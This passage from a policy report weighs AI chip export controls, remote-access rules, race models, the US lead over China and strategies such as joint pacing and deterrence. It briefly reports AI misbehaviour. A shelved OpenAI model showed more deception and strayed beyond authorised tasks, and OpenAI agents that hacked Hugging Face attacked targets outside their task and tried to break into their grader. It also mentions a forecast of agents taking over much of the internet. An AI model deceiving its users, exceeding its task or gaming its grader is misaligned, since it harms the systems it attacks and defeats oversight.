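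These terms have one safety benefit, which is protection against theft. If Larkfield, the hypothetical American developer, trained Heron's successor in Abu Dhabi, guards, access logs and staff checks would make it harder for a spy to steal the model's parameters. The European code also requires protection against such theft. But the published terms don't require Larkfield to test whether the model could help with biological weapons before anyone uses it.

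Critics of such deals worry that the United States is moving valuable equipment to countries that also have ties to China. Supporters reply that these countries would otherwise buy from Huawei. That argument is weaker now that Huawei has shelved its foreign sales, so Washington could probably ask for more in return. The deals also carry a physical risk that no contract can remove. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that a war in the Middle East recently disrupted gas markets and raised the cost of electricity in many regions. A developer with a large share of its chips in the Gulf would have to plan for more serious disruption than that.

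### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies can rent time on chips in other countries instead of importing them. The United States moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual arrangement.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Computing power is significant if the chips providing it have a combined score above 12 million, where each chip's score is its speed multiplied by the length of the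 numbers it handles. One Nvidia B200 scores about 40,000, so the threshold is about 300 of them.

For example, a data centre in Malaysia could rent 250 B200s to a Chinese games company without crossing the threshold. If Moonshot asked for 1,000, the data centre's supplier would need a licence. Linked data centres count together under the rule, so the operator couldn't avoid it by spreading the chips over four connected sites. A 10²⁶-operation run would take more than ten years at the threshold and 40 percent utilisation, so the limit allows ordinary business but rules out training a frontier model.

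Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It also formally scraps the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of some models' parameters.

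Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the government considers likely routes for diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report on the sales. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean rival has to apply for one. The exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage, though it may be reasonable because the United States can supervise them more easily. Membership of Pax Silica didn't exempt Singapore, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the government put the rule on public display.

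The government also threatened import restrictions or further licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, Stan reports. Malaysia told its data centres to comply within two days of the rule's release, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country had a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in the industry since 2021.

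The rule could also affect Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. If that forecast is right, the rule would give other governments more time to prepare for each new Chinese open-weight model. But Moonshot could still publish the model without any safety test, because the rule restricts who may rent chips and doesn't regulate what they train.

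### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, proposed using the same power for safety in *Chips for Peace* (2024), an article for Lawfare. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to make three linked commitments:

1. They would regulate frontier AI in their own countries to reduce risks to public safety and global security.
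2. They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
3. They would stop countries outside the group from undermining these aims, including by controlling exports of chips and other inputs.

The second commitment gives outsiders a reason to join, and the third puts them at a disadvantage if they don't. Dario Amodei's June 2026 plan works similarly, since countries that meet a coalition's standards would get a share of its chips.

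Much of the system needed to enforce a shared standard already exists. Under the November rule, a Malaysian data centre has to know whether a customer is Chinese. Under an agreement like O'Keefe's, it could also have to know whether a customer planned to train a frontier model and had agreed to have it tested. If Larkfield wanted 100,000 chips there, it would show the operator that a body such as Britain's testing institute had arranged to examine the finished model. If Larkfield later refused the test, the operator would have to end the contract or risk losing its next delivery of chips. This would give a shared standard a penalty that neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call has.

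The first commitment is the hardest for the United States, because it can't credibly demand mandatory tests from Malaysia while its own review framework is voluntary and secret. The agreement would also do little to constrain developers with enough chips at home, and every leading American company has enough. Congress would have to regulate those companies before the chip controls could support a standard abroad.

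Another objection is that each added condition makes American chips less attractive. Buyers may accept a ban on Chinese customers and a safety test, but a long list of conditions would encourage them to wait for Huawei. However, Huawei has few chips to sell abroad, and Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Buyers would therefore probably accept fairly demanding terms for several years, though the United States and its allies have used the first of those years to ask for other things.

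### What each ally can offer

The United States has the chips, but many Americans oppose data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

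Forty-one local votes can't stop construction across a country with 56 gigawatts of data centres, and companies can build in other towns. But if opposition spreads, American companies will need more sites abroad. A country with spare electricity and residents who accept data centres could offer sites in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips, or for notice and reasons before Washington cuts off access to a model. The Gulf states are well placed to do this because they can also pay for the buildings. Voters in a democratic allied country might object for the same reasons as American voters.

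Europe is trying to offer computing power of its own. On 13 November, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts. At that price, €30 billion would pay for roughly one gigawatt across the seven sites, enough for about as much computing power as Colossus 2 already has. This estimate is rough because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips differ in price.

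Seven such centres would be enough to train a frontier model in Europe, and would give governments somewhere to run important services if they lost access to American ones. But the centres would still depend on American chips. Von der Leyen put the cost of broader technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). Until then, Europe's best bargaining assets are its large market, its regulators' power over that market and the Dutch machines.

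The allies have hardly begun to negotiate together over electricity, and on that subject the G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 addressed only energy consumption. Measuring consumption is a reasonable start, because a country can't plan power for data centres without knowing how much they use. But it doesn't settle which members should host new sites, who should pay for the grid connections, or what a host should get in return.

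## When safety rules cost strategic advantage and when they add to it

If the United States used its chips as leverage to spread a shared standard, American developers would have to meet the standard too, and opponents say this would help China catch up. A rule weakens its adopter's position when it slows the adopter down and doesn't bind a close rival. But some rules make a lead harder to steal or require the rival to slow down as well. In a simple model of a race, the effect of a rule depends heavily on who has to follow it.

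### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's s is also its chance of building a safe and profitable AI instead of causing a disaster. A team that wins with s = 0.3 therefore has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

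The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it cares only about winning.

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical American developer, has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.6, so Larkfield leads by 0.3. Both care only about winning, and each knows the other's capability. The rival gets nothing from losing, so it will cut its safety effort, s, to 0 if it has to, for a score of 0.6. Larkfield can match that score with s = 0.3. If it chose s = 0.4, its score would fall to 0.5, and the rival could win with an s just under 0.1. The most safety effort Larkfield can make and still be sure of winning is therefore just under its lead of 0.3.

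The paper does not include safety rules, but they are easy to add. The table shows what happens under four of them.

| Rule | Larkfield's s | Rival's s | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | Larkfield | 70% |
| Both must reach 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Larkfield | 20% |
| Only Larkfield must reach 0.31 | 0.31 | Just under 0.01 | Rival | Over 99% |
| Only Larkfield must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | Just under 0.2 | Rival | Just over 80% |
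| Only Larkfield must reach 0.7 | 0.7 | Just under 0.4 | Rival | Just over 60% |

With a shared safety minimum of 0.5, the rival's best score is 0.1, and Larkfield can match it while putting 0.8 into safety. Larkfield keeps its whole lead and uses all of it to exceed the minimum. If the same rule binds only Larkfield, the rival wins and the world is in more danger than it was without a rule.

The effects of a one-sided rule depend on how strict it is. A minimum of 0.3 or less doesn't disadvantage Larkfield, because it would have taken that much care anyway. The most dangerous minimum is slightly above Larkfield's lead, because the rival can then win only by abandoning nearly all precautions. At 0.7, the rival wins so easily that it can be more careful than Larkfield would have been with no rule. Larkfield's government would hate that result, but a country that didn't care who won might prefer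 it.

Less enmity also helps. At an enmity of 0.5, Larkfield could keep its safety effort at 0.6 without a rule. The rival would value a success by Larkfield half as much as its own, so Larkfield's 60 percent chance of success would be worth 0.3 to it. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety effort to 0.3, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. For two teams that care only about winning, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 67 percent if both teams know both. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent.

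The result on information is a problem for shared standards, because developers can learn from published test scores how close their rivals are. Anthropic's policy since February 2026 already depends on such knowledge, because one of its promises to delay applies only while the company has a significant lead. An inspector could in principle confirm that Larkfield had met a safety minimum without revealing how capable Heron was, but this would be hard in practice because tests for dangerous abilities also measure capability.

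### Where real races differ

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be more realistic. Real teams would be unsure of one another's capabilities, feel different amounts of enmity and adjust their precautions over time.

A more basic objection is that safety doesn't always slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is truer now that companies sell agents. A customer has little use for an agent that deceives its user or strays from its task, so a developer that fixes these faults gets a better product. Filters against biological misuse, however, do nothing for an honest customer and sometimes block harmless requests.

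The model also has only one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, several companies sell frontier models and overtake one another every few months. Falling behind once is therefore less serious than in the model, so developers have less reason to cut precautions. But a careless developer can do harm without being in the lead, for example by publishing an unfiltered open-weight model.

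The shared minimum in the table works only if both sides obey it. If the rival could secretly cut its safety effort from 0.5 to 0.3, Larkfield would have to lower its own from 0.8 to 0.6 to be sure of winning. The honest leader has to give up as much safety as the rival can cut without being detected, so the benefit of a shared rule depends on verification. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion proposed adding a government regulator to the model, which would be one way to study this.

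### How long the American lead is

Western experts generally put the leading American models around six months ahead of China's, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, a September New York Times article by Volz and Metz (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, gave a similar estimate in November. He wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

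*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That could still be consistent with a six-month lead. A common way to convert scores into time is to find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. If a Chinese model scores 70 in December and the first American model to score 70 came out in June, the lead is six months. A 3 percent gap may represent a few weeks on a test where scores rise quickly, but the last 3 percent of a nearly solved test could take a year.

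This method covers only models that people can test, so it would have left out Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company withheld from wide release in April. The real American lead may therefore be longer than the lead estimated from the scores.

Reports also disagree on whether the gap is growing. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing it. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Six months is a reasonable working figure, but a careful government would plan for anything from three months to a year.

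In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for a government considering a slowdown, the current gap between American and Chinese models matters less than what the gap would become if American developers slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those developers get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes.

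Suppose American developers had a six-month lead and made no progress for four months. If Chinese progress were entirely independent of American models, the lead would shrink to two months. If half of it depended on new American models, Chinese developers would advance only two months in that time, and the lead would still be four. They could keep learning from existing American models for a while, though, so their progress would slow less at first. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese progress and seems relatively fixable. If they are right, measures against distillation would reduce how much of their lead American developers lose by slowing down.

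### Two companies that waited

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's parameters and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

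The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues, including the search for better training methods.

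Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. Releasing the next model six weeks late would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, so the commercial cost could be considerable. The delay does little to postpone danger, but that wasn't its main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its parameters much harder to steal, it will gain a good deal of security and lose two or three days of progress.

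Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its chips for later training stages anyway. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, and these evaluators may be able to answer this.

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the second-ranked model on Artificial Analysis' index.

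OpenAI therefore seems to have gone about a month without a new top model and stayed near the front. It probably lost some sales, though releasing a deceptive model might have cost it more. Both cases are evidence that a leading company can survive a short, voluntary delay. They are weaker evidence that it could survive a six-month delay, or one that a government imposes on American companies while their Chinese rivals continue.

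### What six months would pay for

When a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help build the next one. This is a trial of the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law. The table compares Lifland's estimates of these waits with a six-month lead, on the pessimistic assumption that China gains a day for every day the United States loses.

| Measure | Median delay | Share of a six-month lead |
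|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | 1–2% |
| 14-day wait for each model | 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research | 8% |
| | 4 weeks, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 15% |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | 2 months, to full automation of AI research | 33% |
| | 3.5–5 months, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 58–83% |

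The 14-day figures assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the figures are medians of wide distributions.

A six-month lead could absorb the delay from any of these measures, but only just for the longest. Testing before release takes less time. The federal review lasts up to 30 days, and developers can continue their research in the meantime. A standard that required only tests, security and incident reports would probably use up a small part of the lead.

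The United States' lead over China is shorter than the delay that the people most worried about the technology want. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is at least twice the usual estimate of the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. The two disagree about how hard the problem is, but on either estimate the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

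### How a rule can add to an advantage

Security against theft has the clearest benefit. In the race model, a rival that stole a copy of Larkfield's work would raise its own capability from 0.6 to 0.9. Larkfield would lose its lead, and without a shared minimum for safety effort, any effort it made would put it behind. A rule requiring every American developer to protect its model parameters would preserve the lead that makes other precautions possible. Companies already have a reason to protect their parameters, but they may invest too little because some of the harm from a theft falls on their country and their competitors.

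Some safety rules weaken security. Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models, and each person given access is someone a spy could recruit. A rival can also use shared transcripts as training data. Larkfield could reduce these risks by having evaluators work on its premises and use its computers, although small evaluation groups might find that expensive.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described how a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic recruit. When candidates accept a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic has prospered, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes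 it as winning the AI race, although the article argues that AI companies should not police themselves.

It is hard to tell from this whether caution made Anthropic successful or success allowed it to be cautious. The recruitment story comes from Amodei himself, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them. There is less evidence about customers. American companies' heavy use of Chinese open-weight models suggests that many buyers put safety second. Banks and governments may be more careful, and a common test could help Larkfield sell to them.

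A country can also gain by setting terms that others must meet. In the second row of the race table, the shared minimum lets the leader take far more care without losing. The country's companies might also benefit commercially. If the standard required an experiment like the one Larkfield ran on Heron, with 100 volunteers, Larkfield would already have the staff and the laboratory, while a newcomer would have to find them. People also call this kind of gain regulatory capture, so a government should want rules that reduce danger even when they don't favour its own companies.

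The main difficulty is getting others to accept the safety rules. Europe's code has had little visible effect abroad, the United States has mostly used access to its chips to seek concessions other than safety rules, and China has its own rules and has proposed its own organisation.

Rules that prevent accidents can also protect a lead. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. After an accident on that scale, governments would probably halt development for longer than any test takes, and they might do so in a panic.

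So far, however, careless developers have suffered little from their accidents. Hugging Face suffered the attack, while OpenAI remains one of the three leading companies, though OpenAI and Anthropic may yet face European fines. Since others bear much of the harm, a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. This is a good reason for a rule, but it also means that fewer accidents benefit the country more reliably than they benefit any single company.

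### Four strategies

Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead in AI and use part of it to make AI safer. In a June plan for a coalition that shares chips, Amodei credits American export controls with much of the present lead. Amodei writes that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten chip controls.

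This strategy suits the race model well, because the leader's safety effort depends on its lead. But the other side can see what the lead is for. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and a Chinese leader who believed this would have a strong reason to race harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would produce military domination, and for how long. Amodei's comparison does not answer this, because it assumes a lead about six times the usual estimate. Manufacturing, energy and logistics may matter more than a six-month difference between models.

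David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, represents the view that the United States should race without added rules. *America's AI Action Plan*, which Sacks signed with two other officials in July 2025, describes a race for global dominance and calls for removing regulations that slow it. The plan still supports some controls, namely government testing for national-security risks and stronger enforcement of export controls on chips. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump against a slowdown.

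The one-sided rows of the race table support this view. An American rule that delayed American developers by more than their lead could let China win and make the world less safe, and a government can't be sure in advance how large the lead is. But in the same model, the leader has a 70 percent chance of disaster when there are no rules. To prefer that race, a government would have to believe that the real chance of disaster is much lower, or that companies will take enough care without being required to. The summer's accidents count against the second belief. The argument is also weak against rules that cause little delay, such as those on security and incident reporting.

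The third strategy is to pace development jointly. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

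The letter's reasoning is close to that of the race model. AI may soon automate AI research and advance faster than people can understand or control it, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories want the option of a slowdown, which requires ways to check that everyone is complying, but they do not ask for one now. People who disagree about how fast to go can therefore easily sign the letter, and Amodei could sign it while rejecting a pause.

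Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A pause might persuade China, but it would use up the US lead while the talks continued, and Chinese negotiators would know that. The letter's approach avoids this problem but may be too slow, because nobody has yet built the tools it asks for.

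Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed a strategy of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to overwhelming AI power would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. The rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back because it knew that a bid for dominance would fail. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing in chips and military technology.

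Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or sign anything. But they do have to detect a bid for dominance before it succeeds. This is harder than recognising a nuclear missile launch, because a training run for a dangerous model looks much like any other. Satellite images can show that a data centre is running but not what it is training, and even a frontier model may not need an exceptionally large run. A state that mistook an ordinary project for a bid for dominance could start a war.

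Deterrence also conflicts with the best-supported benefit of safety rules. If Larkfield secured Heron so well that Chinese agents could neither steal it nor watch its development, the American lead would be safer, but China would have less warning of a dangerous project and fewer ways to stop it short of bombing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections and greater transparency to reduce such fears. Inspectors would need much the same access to data centres and records as they would to check a joint slowdown.
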